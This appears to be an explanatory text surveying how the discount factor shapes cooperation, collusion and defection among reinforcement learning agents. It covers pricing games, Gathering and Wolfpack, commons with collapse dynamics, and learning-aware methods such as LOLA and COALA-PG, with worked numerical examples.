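The values of γ do not match the theory, though. Lower prices in booms appeared at γ from 0.70 to 0.85, where patient sellers could have used harsh punishments to sustain monopoly prices in both states. The learners behaved as if they were less patient than their discount factor, as they did with constant demand. At high γ, they also failed to take full advantage of booms. Some pairs charged more in booms, but their two sellers often set different prices, so the one with the higher price sold nothing. These pairs earned only 67 percent of the monopoly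 profit.

Ye also forced undercuts at γ = 0.96. Among pairs with a constant price, the smallest possible undercut was profitable in 17 percent of cases when made in a slump and 31 percent when made in a boom. Larger undercuts were profitable even less often. As in the original pricing game, these tests cover only a single undercut, so they do not rule out a better plan with several.

### Deep learning and the length of a pricing period

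The discount factor in these experiments applies to one pricing period, which may be very short in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that γ = 0.99 per half hour gives a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷. A firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 that reprices every hour would need a γ of about 0.999994, where tabular Q-learning works badly. Realistic discount factors can therefore lie outside the range of the sweeps.

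Frick avoids the problem by training agents to maximise their average profit per period. This objective weights all periods equally and is the limiting case as the discount factor approaches one. The agents use soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method, to choose prices from a continuous range in the same market as the original pricing study.

After 50,000 periods, the profit gain averaged about 30 percent across 100 runs and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Frick then forced single undercuts and compared the discounted profits, using γ = 0.95 only for this evaluation. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. When it was profitable, the gain was usually less than 1 percent. The agents trained without discounting therefore cooperated less than the tabular Q-learners did at γ = 0.95, though they also differed in their networks, exploration and training length.

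The choice of algorithm can also matter more than the discount factor. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with two deep methods, deep Q-networks and PPO, in 20 runs each. Both deep methods settled near the competitive price, while the tabular learners charged more. In Frick's simulations, however, PPO reached profit gains above 80 percent within about 5,000 periods by charging a high price whatever its rival did. A rival could easily exploit this strategy, and no discount factor would justify it.

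## Gathering and Wolfpack: patient agents that defected more

The pricing algorithms mostly earned higher joint profits when γ was higher. In a well-known experiment with two simulated worlds, Gathering and Wolfpack, however, agents with a higher γ defected more in both.

### Two games on a grid

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, call their games sequential social dilemmas. An agent has to learn a series of movements to cooperate or defect, rather than simply choosing one or the other.

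In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game, but a hit earns no reward. Cooperating means leaving the rival alone, so the researchers measure defection by how often an agent fires its beam.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of defection is 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture. It is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always capture the prey together.

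Each agent learns independently with its own deep Q-network, which has two hidden layers of 32 units and no recurrent memory. The network's input is the agent's current view of the grid. The default γ is 0.99, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

To classify the dilemmas in each game, the researchers paired policies from training conditions that produced peaceful or aggressive behaviour and used their rewards to estimate T, R, P and S. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. P exceeds S in that game because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival gets none. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents.

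### What happened when γ changed

The researchers compared agents with higher and lower discount factors (γ) across a range of apple supplies in Gathering and a range of team bonuses in Wolfpack. In both games, the agents with the higher γ defected more readily. The researchers describe the direction of this effect but do not quantify it. In Gathering, the effect depended on scarcity, and even the patient agents did not learn to tag their rivals when apples were very abundant.

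They also varied the amount of stored experience that each network trained on and the size of the network.

| Setting increased | Tagging in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | more | more |
| Stored experience | less | less |
| Network size | more | fewer |

The researchers explain the last two rows by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, more experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, while in Wolfpack it gives wolves more chances to learn to hunt together. A larger network helps with whichever behaviour requires more coordination. That is defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

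### Tagging as an investment

The researchers suggest a different reason for the effect of γ in Gathering. Tagging benefits the agent only later, when it can collect apples without interference, so an agent that gives more weight to later rewards has more reason to tag.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an agent collects 0.1 apples per step while its rival is on the map and 0.2 while it is alone. Chasing and aiming take 10 steps, during which the agent collects nothing. A hit then removes the rival for 25 steps. Without discounting, tagging costs 1 apple and brings in 2.5 extra apples. With discounting, the cost is

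0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

and the gain is

0.1 × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … + γ³⁴).

| γ | Apples lost while aiming | Extra apples while alone | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | +0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.01 | +1.05 |

Tagging breaks even at a γ of about 0.945, so an agent with an effective horizon of 10 steps does better to keep picking apples, while one with a horizon of 100 steps does better to tag.

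The example also shows why the effect disappears when apples are abundant. If apples grow back faster than the agent can pick them, it collects 0.2 per step whether or not the rival is there. Tagging then means giving up ten steps of picking for no gain, so it is a bad choice at every γ.

Patience can change how an agent forages even without a rival. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) compares twelve lone foragers, three at each of four discount factors (γ). They tended to stay too long in a patch, but those with a higher γ left closer to the best time. The correlation between γ and the error in leaving time was −0.66. Travelling to a new patch, like aiming at a rival, gives up reward now for more later.

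In a larger version of Gathering, agents can take a long time to learn that attacking is worthwhile. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave a group of similar agents a beam that tags another agent, removing it for 25 steps. The agents found no benefit in tagging at first and soon stopped. They started again after about 1,500 episodes, when they had become good enough at harvesting to make apples scarce, and later tagged when apples were more plentiful too. After 3,000 episodes, a policy that tagged got more reward than one that did not, however many others tagged. Yet the group collected the most when seven of its members did not tag.

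### The unexplained result in Wolfpack

The researchers do not say why patient wolves hunted alone more often. The explanation for Gathering does not apply to Wolfpack, because cooperation there seems to require patience. Suppose a wolf next to the prey can capture it now for a reward of 1, or wait 20 steps for its partner and receive 2. Waiting is worth 2γ²⁰, which is 0.72 at γ = 0.95 and 1.64 at γ = 0.99, so only the more patient wolf should wait.

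If another hunt follows each capture, waiting also delays all later rewards, but this doesn't reverse the prediction. With 40 steps between a capture and the next chance to strike, always waiting is worth 0.66 times as much as always hunting alone at γ = 0.95 and 1.20 times as much at γ = 0.99. In this simple model, the relative value of waiting rises with γ whatever the length of the hunt.

Patient wolves may have defected more because patience made joint hunting harder to learn. A high γ makes value estimates larger and their errors more harmful, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lower γ can act as regularization. The other two settings fit this explanation, since more experience and larger networks both reduced lone captures. In Gathering, the same difficulty should have reduced tagging, so the stronger incentive to tag must have outweighed it. Repeating the comparison with much larger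 networks and more experience could test this explanation. If learning difficulty is the cause, the gap between patient and impatient wolves should shrink or reverse.

### Why this does not contradict the theory of repeated games

The thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat apply to partners that retaliate. The example above did not include retaliation, and adding it changes the result. Suppose a tagged rival always comes back, spends 10 steps aiming and then removes the agent for 25 steps. The agent loses 0.1 apples per step from step 45 to step 69. At γ = 0.99 the discounted loss is 1.41 apples, more than the net gain of 1.05, so the agent does better not to tag.

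To retaliate in this way, the rival must know that the agent tagged it, but agents in Gathering receive only the current screen. When a rival returns to the map, it sees some apples and perhaps the other agent, much as it would if nobody had fired. Its policy may be to attack or to pick apples, but it can hardly depend on who attacked earlier. The agent can therefore expect about the same treatment whether or not it tags, so the loss of 1.41 drops out of the comparison, as it did for partners without memory in the matrix game. The discount factor γ then changes only the value of the time the agent spends alone.

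The screen may hold some clues to earlier events, such as a patch stripped of apples, but the experiment provides no evidence that the agents learned even a weak form of reciprocity from them. Steady cooperation in Gathering can be explained without reciprocity, because peaceful picking earns the most reward when apples are plentiful.

The default discount factor did not prevent reciprocity, at least with the numbers used here. One attack and its aftermath take 35 steps, and 0.99³⁵ is 0.70, which is above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 under the customary payoffs. The prospect of retaliation could therefore have deterred an agent at γ = 0.99 if its rival had been able to retaliate.

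### Other experiments with γ in games of movement

Few later studies of such games have varied γ. Perolat and colleagues did, mixing agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 in one population. Their appendix plots the average return of each type for every mixture, but they do not discuss the curves. Returns alone would not show whether the patient agents defected more, because an agent can get a higher return either by tagging its rivals or by harvesting more skilfully.

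Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, studied two foragers on a line of sites. One end holds a known reward of 1 per step, and the other holds a larger reward R that neither forager has discovered. Foragers at the same site split its reward. Each has a fixed exploration rate, the probability of moving at random instead of toward the best reward it has found. The researchers calculated which pairs of rates are equilibria and which pair yields the highest total reward.

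Pairs often ended with both foragers exploring or both staying at the near end, though the best total required one to explore and the other to stay. Across three discount factors, the largest shortfall from the best total grew as the horizon lengthened. The foragers' movement rule does not depend on γ for the values studied, so the change must come from what each exploration rate is worth, not from difficulty learning at a high γ.

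In a simplified case, patience can lower the total reward. Let R be 5 and the distance 8 steps, and suppose both foragers know about the far reward. One is already there, earning 5 per step, while the other earns 1 at the near end, for a total of 6. If the second forager moves to the far end, each earns 2.5, for a total of 5. It earns nothing during the 8 steps it takes to get there, so moving is worthwhile only if 2.5γ⁸ exceeds 1, or γ is above about 0.89. A less patient forager would stay where it is, and the other would keep earning 5. As in Gathering, patience makes it worthwhile to give up reward now to take a share of another agent's reward later.

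This dilemma is weaker than the ones considered so far, because the arrangement with the highest total leaves one forager with the small reward, and that forager would rather share the large one. At every γ that Wolfe and Plotkin tested, some alternative made both foragers better off in at most about 2 percent of the strict dilemmas. Their result shows that a longer horizon can increase the collective loss from competition, but it provides little evidence about whether patient agents can keep a bargain that benefits both.

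*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) describes a turn-taking game in which patience helped independent Q-learners. When the agents could not change course after choosing, they could always learn to take turns if γ was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people needed about 25 rounds. When the agents could change course, they learned to put off the decision by switching back and forth, so the researchers had to cap the episode length. The researchers also report that turn-taking disappeared at γ = 0.99. The two conditions differ in more than γ, so comparing them does not isolate a threshold, but the results do show that patience need not favour the aggressive option.

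### What a fair test would need

To test whether patience supports reciprocity in Gathering, an experimenter would first have to make reciprocity possible. Agents could use recurrent networks to remember earlier attacks, or the environment could visibly mark any agent that had recently fired. A potential attacker needs this information too. Without it, its Q-network assigns the same value to the screen on which a rival has just returned, whether or not the rival is about to retaliate. Because Q-learning bootstraps from that value, the estimated value of tagging never fully reflects the losses from retaliation.

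Memory can also improve behaviour for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), adding a recurrent memory led even a lone forager to more sustainable strategies. With ten foragers, those with memory survived more often, but most still died, and no type of agent overcame the collective problem. Comparing agents with and without memory would therefore require a control in which each agent forages alone. A more direct test for reciprocity is to force one agent to tag its partner and see whether the partner becomes more likely to fire back.

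The test should also distinguish firing in retaliation from firing to gain sole access to the apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a beam that makes this easier. A hit reduces the target's reward by 50 and the firing agent's by 1, but both stay in the game. Firing therefore doesn't give an agent a period alone with the apples, although a penalized rival may learn to keep away. If patient agents still fired more at peaceful partners, that would count against the investment explanation. Hughes and colleagues did not report a sweep over γ with this beam.

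They also treat the difficulty of connecting an action to its delayed consequences as a separate problem. In their experiments, an extra reward signal that discouraged unequal earnings improved cooperation, but not when the signal came late. A sweep over γ should therefore include a version in which retaliation follows within a few steps. If patient agents cooperate only in that version, their defection in the others is more likely due to slow learning about delayed punishment than to a lack of incentive.

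With 35 steps between encounters, γ = 0.95 per step gives a discount factor of only 0.17 from one encounter to the next, compared with 0.49 at γ = 0.98 and 0.70 at γ = 0.99. Comparing 0.9 with 0.95 would therefore test the value of tagging, but both values are too low for reciprocity to support cooperation under the customary payoffs. Because the payoffs in Gathering change with the apple supply, the experimenter would have to estimate them before choosing which values of γ to compare.

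In Harvest, a related game in which overpicked apples stop growing back, *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainable harvesting to agents that remove their competitors, not to voluntary restraint. More beam use can accompany a higher total harvest in that game, so the experimenter should record the total and how equally the agents share it, as well as the number of shots.

An experimenter could avoid the complications of simultaneous learning by first training one agent at several values of γ against two scripted partners, one that always picks apples peacefully and one that returns every tag once. In the numerical example, tagging at γ = 0.99 is worth 1.05 apples against the peaceful partner and −0.36 against the retaliator. If patient learners tagged only the peaceful partner, the same discount factor would have produced both defection and cooperation, depending on whether the partner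 retaliated.

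## Shared environments that degrade when agents defect

When agents share a fishery or a patch of apples, an agent that takes too much now leaves less for everyone later, including itself. A patient agent may therefore hold back even if its partner never retaliates against defection.

In a repeated matrix game, an agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that has no memory. In a shared environment it can have one, because defecting can degrade the state in which the next step begins. The agents must be able to see the current state, but they need not know who caused it or recognise each other. An experimenter can therefore distinguish this mechanism from reciprocity by pairing an agent with a script that always cooperates. The agent should learn to defect in a matrix game, however patient it is, but should keep cooperating in a shared environment if the state of the environment is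 what deters it from defecting.

### A prosperous state and a degraded state

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of deterrence in a public goods game, where each player can contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally. The agents play while the environment is prosperous, and each one that defects by contributing nothing makes a collapse more likely. After a collapse, everyone receives a fixed bad payoff, called the impact, until the environment recovers. Barfuss's lecture text *Dynamic Interactions* (2024/2025) works through a two-agent version in which the chance of recovery is the same at every step, whatever the agents do.

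Suppose each contribution is 1 and the pot is multiplied by 1.2. While the environment is prosperous, two cooperators earn 0.2 each, a lone defector earns 0.6, a lone cooperator earns −0.4, and two defectors earn nothing. Each defector adds 0.1 to the probability of collapse. Both agents get −1 instead in the step when the environment collapses and in every step it stays degraded. The recovery probability is 0.05 per step, so the degraded state lasts 20 steps on average.

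Take an agent whose partner always cooperates. Cooperating earns it 0.2 now. Defecting earns 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, which is 0.44 on average, so the immediate gain is 0.24. But there is now a one-in-ten chance that the next step begins in the degraded state, where the agent gets −1 per step instead of 0.2. Allowing for recovery, the discounted loss from starting there is 1.2/(1−0.95γ), and cooperation is better when

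0.1 × γ × 1.2/(1−0.95γ) > 0.24, or γ > 0.69.

Against a partner that always defects, the threshold is about 0.95. The prosperous state is then worth less to the agent, because it yields less reward and the partner will probably ruin it soon anyway.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the lower threshold, 0.69, and a stag hunt between 0.69 and 0.95. Above 0.95, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, which Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call a comedy of the commons.

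The table shows how the thresholds depend on the environment, using the formulas in Barfuss's text. The first row is the example above.

| Collapse probability if both defect | Recovery probability | Impact | Cooperating with a cooperator pays | Cooperating with anyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −1 | above 0.69 | above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | above 0.92 | at no γ |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −2 | above 0.40 | above 0.57 |
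| 0.2 | 0.05 | −5 | at every γ | at every γ |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | at no γ | at no γ |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | −1 | at no γ | at no γ |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | −10 | above 0.77 | above 0.79 |

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues found that concern for the future can turn the tragedy of the commons into a comedy, where cooperation dominates, if the collapse is severe enough and distant in time. The table suggests why both conditions matter. Patience makes no difference when a severe collapse is likely to come immediately, because that deters even an agent with γ = 0 from defecting, while a collapse that is mild and distant doesn't deter any agent.

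They also found that even strong concern for the future is not enough under some conditions, such as fast recovery. With a recovery probability of 0.5, the damage ends so soon that the expected later loss from a defection only approaches the immediate gain as γ approaches 1 (0.1 × 1.2/0.5 = 0.24). Grim trigger has no such limit because its punishment never ends. A temporary collapse is more like win-stay, lose-shift, which no γ below 1 could make stable under the customary payoffs.

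When the same total collapse risk is divided among N agents, the collapse impact needed to deter a lone defector grows roughly in proportion to N, because the defector saves nearly the whole cost of contributing but adds only 1/N of the risk. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues show that the critical impact per agent approaches a fixed value in large groups, and that this value does not depend on how much the pot multiplies contributions. With the numbers in the first row, deterring one of 100 cooperators from defecting would take an impact of about 68 times the cost of contributing at γ = 0.9, and about 23 times as γ approaches 1.

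### When a longer horizon creates the dilemma

In the public goods game, agents also affect each other's payoffs directly. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) removed this link in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, so that agents interact only through the environment. They found that the environment alone can produce several kinds of incentives, some favouring conservation and others working against it.

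The choice between them can depend on γ, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent in the prosperous state earns 1 per step if it holds back and 1.5 if it overuses the resource, whatever the other agent does. In the degraded state it earns nothing. Each overuser adds 0.1 to the probability that the next state is degraded, and the recovery probability is again 0.05.

Below γ = 0.74, both agents get a higher discounted return if both overuse the resource, so their interests do not conflict. Between 0.74 and 0.87, both would do better if both held back, but each still gains by overusing. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore creates a social dilemma. Above 0.87, holding back is the best reply to a partner that does the same, and above 0.95 it is best whatever the partner does. An experimenter who tested only 0.7 and 0.8 would see overuse at both values, although only at 0.8 would both agents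 get a higher discounted return if both held back.

### Which outcome learners reach

Between the two thresholds, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on how the agents learn. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues used a form of actor-critic learning. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), it resembles the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. The method removes the noise of trial and error by calculating the average return of each action in each state, given how all agents currently behave. It then multiplies the action's probability by a factor that grows with this return, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Actions with above-average returns become more likely at every update.

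In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) ran such dynamics on the two-agent game with a collapse probability of 0.2 if both defect, a recovery probability of 0.01 and an impact of −5. They started from 250 random pairs of strategies at each value of γ. Below about 0.7 every pair ended in full defection, and above about 0.85 every pair ended in full cooperation. In between, each pair ended in either full defection or full cooperation, depending on its starting strategies. The average rate of cooperation rose smoothly over this range only because a growing share of pairs ended in full cooperation.

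The researchers then changed γ slowly while the agents continued to learn. As γ rose, the agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83, and as it fell, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. This dependence on the past, called hysteresis, matters for anyone who adjusts γ during training, because two pairs that finish at 0.75 can behave in opposite ways if one reached that value from above and the other from below.

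Learning was also slow near the transition. At a γ of about 0.75, it took roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. Two runs with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled after about 180 updates and barely changed for another 200. Then one moved to cooperation and the other to defection. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence that training has finished.

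Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026), in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, state that these noise-free calculations describe real learners well only if the noise is weak and the dynamics lead to separate stable points rather than to something more complicated. Under these conditions, noisy learners spend most of their time near those points. The noise can also influence which point they reach, and Barfuss, Flack and colleagues report that it greatly helps agents learn to cooperate. The noise-free method could therefore underestimate cooperation where both outcomes are stable.

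### When only cooperation restores the environment

Recovery in these models happens by chance, but Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game in which it depends on the agents' actions. A cooperator gives up c in both states, and its partner receives b_A in the good state A but only b_B in the degraded state B. The next state is A if both agents cooperate and B if either defects. Each agent sees only the current state, not its partner's last move.

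By the stability test they applied to the prisoner's dilemma, and with rare exploration, two cooperative strategies can last:

- Cooperating in A and defecting in B is stable when γ > c/b_A.
- Cooperating in both states is stable when γ > c/(b_A−b_B).

Let c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1. Under the first strategy, an agent that defects in state A gains 1 but moves the environment to the degraded state, where both agents defect from then on. Each agent then loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold discount factor is 1/3. This strategy works like grim trigger, except that agents respond to the state of the environment instead of remembering what their partner did.

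Under the second strategy, the partner cooperates whatever happens. A defection still gains 1, but in the next round the partner's cooperation is worth 1 instead of 3. The discounted loss is 2γ, so the threshold for γ is 1/2. The same comparison holds in state B, where a defection delays recovery by one round. Unconditional cooperation can be stable here, but only if the degraded state is bad enough. It is never stable in an ordinary repeated donation game, because defecting against it doesn't reduce later payoffs. If b_B were 2 instead of 1, the loss would be just γ, and no γ below 1 would make cooperation in both states worthwhile.

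At an exploration rate of 0.01, the first strategy is stable only for γ between about 0.34 and 0.995, almost the same range as for grim trigger and for the same reason. The second, cooperation in both states, has no upper limit on γ. When exploration is rare, it has the same threshold as win-stay, lose-shift, which is 1/2 for b = 3 and c = 1. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.89 for win-stay, lose-shift but only to 0.62 for cooperation in both states. Under this strategy, an accidental defection leads to one poor round, but neither agent defects in return.

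Geng and colleagues simulated Q-learners that initially preferred to defect, with b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The learners consistently switched to cooperating in both states. The other cooperative strategy, like grim trigger in the repeated game, is not stable at a γ this high.

### Public goods in larger groups

The same researchers extended the analysis to groups of k agents that play a public goods game. The pot is multiplied by r_A in the good state and by a smaller r_B in the degraded one. Each defector adds 1/k to the probability of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable if

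k < r_A + γ(r_A−r_B), provided that γ(r_A−r_B) is at least 1.

The side condition guarantees that cooperating is worthwhile in the degraded state for a group of any size. The main condition comes from the good state. If each contribution is 1, a lone defector there gains 1 − r_A/k, because it keeps its contribution but loses the r_A/k it would have got back from it. With probability 1/k, everyone then spends one round in the degraded state, which lowers the defector's payoff by r_A − r_B.

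For r_A = 3 and r_B = 1.5, a defector in a group of four saves 0.25 and expects to lose 0.375γ, so cooperation requires γ > 2/3. The side condition also holds for γ ≥ 2/3. In a group of five, the defector saves 0.4 and expects to lose only 0.3γ, so no γ below 1 can sustain cooperation in both states.

A group of five can still sustain cooperation in the good state alone if γ is above 1/2, because each member then expects the others to stop contributing after the environment degrades. But at an exploration rate of 0.01, accidental defections would degrade the environment after about 200 rounds on average. It would recover only if all five agents cooperated by accident in the same round, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. An experimenter would therefore see almost no cooperation in a long run, even though the agents' strategies would be stable.

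The limit on group size also depends on recovery taking a single round. If unanimous cooperation restores the good state with a probability of only 0.1 per round, each degradation does more harm, and by the more general formula of Geng and colleagues, five agents can cooperate in both states once γ exceeds about 0.90. Cooperation is now harder to sustain in the degraded state, where agents must keep cooperating for a small chance of recovery. Slow recovery thus supports cooperation for the same reason as in the model of Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, but agents that have to bring the recovery about must also be more patient.

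In simulations with 105 agents, r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, cooperation in both states emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew. The formula gives a group size limit of about 4.4.

### From two states to deep reinforcement learning

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues think large multi-agent systems are highly likely to show abrupt transitions and hysteresis too, but they list the conditions for this as an open question. The thresholds should carry over to deep learners more easily than the learning results, because they follow from the payoffs and from how fast the environment changes. They apply to deep learners as much as to tabular ones, as long as the agents can see the relevant state and respond to nothing else.

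The first difficulty for a deep learner may be detecting the degradation. In the small models, each agent directly observes whether the environment is prosperous or degraded, while a deep learner has to infer this from an image. In a game like Harvest, the decline is gradual, and an agent that cannot tell a thinning patch from a healthy one cannot learn the consequences of thinning.

The incentive can also be hard to detect in the value estimates. In the donation game with b_A = 3 and b_B = 1, a single defection at γ = 0.99 lowers the return by half a percent, the same loss as against win-stay, lose-shift. Slow recovery makes this loss larger. In the first public goods example, a defection at the same γ lowers a return of 20 by about 1.8, or 9 percent. But only one defection in ten triggers a collapse, so the agent must average over many attempts to detect the loss.

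In that example, agents that start by acting at random would also spend about two thirds of their time in the degraded state, where they learn nothing because their choices have no effect. Frequent resets to the prosperous state would give them more useful experience, as long as they bootstrap at each reset so that their estimates still include the rest of the degraded period.

Richer environments can also give a patient agent more than one way to secure future rewards. In the two-state models, the only way is to protect the resource. In Harvest, an agent can also drive its competitors away, giving up some immediate reward for more later, as with tagging in Gathering. Raising γ strengthens both incentives, so the same agent may become more careful with the apples and more aggressive toward its rivals.

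## Agents whose horizon spans their partner's learning

Every threshold so far is for a partner whose strategy is fixed. But a partner that is also learning changes its strategy during training, and an agent's actions in one episode are part of the data for the partner's next update. An independent learner ignores this effect however high its γ, because it estimates value as if the partner will keep behaving as it does now. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes typical multi-agent training as myopic for this reason.

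Suppose an agent plays ten-round episodes with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a partner that currently always defects. Without discounting, always defecting earns the agent 10 points per episode. Tit-for-tat earns 9, because it cooperates in the first round and gets 0. No value of γ reverses this order, since the two strategies differ only in the first round. But suppose the partner gradually learns that cooperating with tit-for-tat earns it more, and cooperates from the sixth episode onward. Over 20 episodes, tit-for-tat then earns 5 × 9 + 15 × 30 = 495 points, while always defecting earns 200.

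An agent has two horizons. Its horizon within an episode depends on γ and the episode length. Its horizon across episodes is the number of partner updates over which it considers the effects of its own actions. This number is zero for an independent learner. Bootstrapping at the end of an episode does not raise it, because the added value estimate is also based on the partner's current policy.

The horizon across episodes can have its own discount factor. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) evaluates a pair of policies by the discounted sum of the returns the agents will earn after each future update. Let d be the discount factor per update, and let the episodes in the example continue forever. Tit-for-tat loses 1 point in each of the first five episodes and gains 20 in every later one, so it is worthwhile when 20d⁵ exceeds 1 − d⁵, which means d above about 0.54.

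### Looking one update ahead

An early method with a horizon across episodes was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They compare it with an independent learner, which they call a naive learner. A naive learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to increase its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

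V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner would make in one naive learning step. This change depends on the agent's own policy. A policy that rewards cooperation thus gets credit for making the partner more cooperative after its next update.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested LOLA agents in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. With these payoffs, grim trigger and tit-for-tat can each sustain cooperation if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. Although γ was 0.96, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, close to the −2 of permanent mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with probability 81 percent. Both kinds of learner had the same γ, so the improvement came from looking ahead by one of the partner's learning updates.

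This version of LOLA needs access to its partner's parameters. Agents cooperated less when they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour. In the Coin Game, an agent earns a point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is of that other agent's colour. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they did not.

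LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same.

### Many episodes joined into one

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, let the agent experience its partner's learning instead of calculating it. Their method, COALA-PG, joins many short games, called inner episodes, into one long episode:

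1. The agent and a naive partner play an inner episode. They play several copies in parallel, because the partner needs a batch of games for a usable update.
2. The partner updates its policy from this batch, and the next inner episode begins.
3. After a fixed number of inner episodes, the long episode ends. Only then does the agent update its own policy.

The agent's policy is a recurrent sequence model whose input includes every earlier inner episode in the same long episode, so it can detect that its partner is becoming more cooperative and respond. The naive partner has the same type of network but receives only the current inner episode as input. When training the agent, the code also ignores the end-of-episode signals between inner episodes, so rewards from later inner episodes still count toward the agent's return, much as later rewards do when a learner treats a reset as a truncation.

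A policy-gradient method makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. With B parallel games, COALA-PG credits an action in one of them with

(1/B) × [this game's rewards until the inner episode ends + all B games' rewards in later inner episodes].

Until the partner updates, an action can affect only the game in which it occurs. The update then changes the partner's behaviour in all B games, so the sum should include the rewards from all of them. Each game supplies only about 1/B of the data for the update, but the update affects B games. These effects cancel out, so a larger batch does not hide the agent's influence on its partner.

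Without the second part of the sum, the agent would be a naive learner again, and giving up reward now to make the partner more cooperative later would count as a pure loss. Weighting the second part too lightly has a similar effect. M-FOS, which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022, also spans many partner updates, but its policy-gradient version omits the factor 1/B for the current inner episode. With B = 16 parallel games, that episode counts 16 times too heavily relative to all later ones. The error acts like a steep discount on all reward after the partner's next update, even if γ is 1.

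### From extortion to cooperation

The researchers tested these methods in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each inner episode lasted 10 rounds, and a long episode contained 20 inner episodes, or 200 rounds. They tried γ = 0.999 and γ = 1 for the agent and chose 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 rounds away, after five partner updates, would have had half a percent of the weight of an immediate one.

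When all partners were naive, the COALA-PG agents learned to extort them. Early in the long episode they got their partners to cooperate, and toward the end they exploited that cooperation. M-FOS agents defected from the beginning and earned less.

The term extortion comes from William Press and Freeman Dyson, who in 2012 described strategies that reward a partner's cooperation but keep most of the gain. For example, an agent might cooperate with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns an average of 1.29 per round and the partner 0.43. If the partner always defects, both soon earn nothing. The partner does best by always cooperating, even though the agent then earns three times as much. In a simplified version of the experiment with exact gradients, Meulemans and colleagues found that the agents' learned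 strategies closely matched strategies of this type.

Two extortionate agents cannot both take the larger share. If both used the strategy above, each would eventually defect, and both would then defect forever. But the best reply to such a strategy is to cooperate more, so training two of these agents against each other moves both toward cooperation.

The researchers therefore paired each of four learning-aware agents with a naive partner 75 percent of the time and with another learning-aware agent otherwise. A learning-aware agent's return spans its partner's updates. The agents did not know which kind of partner they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other. Agents trained with M-FOS defected, as did those trained with a simpler rule that credited an action only with rewards from the game in which it was taken, which leaves out most of the benefit of a more cooperative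 partner. Both M-FOS and the simpler rule weaken the influence of later inner episodes without shortening the long episode.

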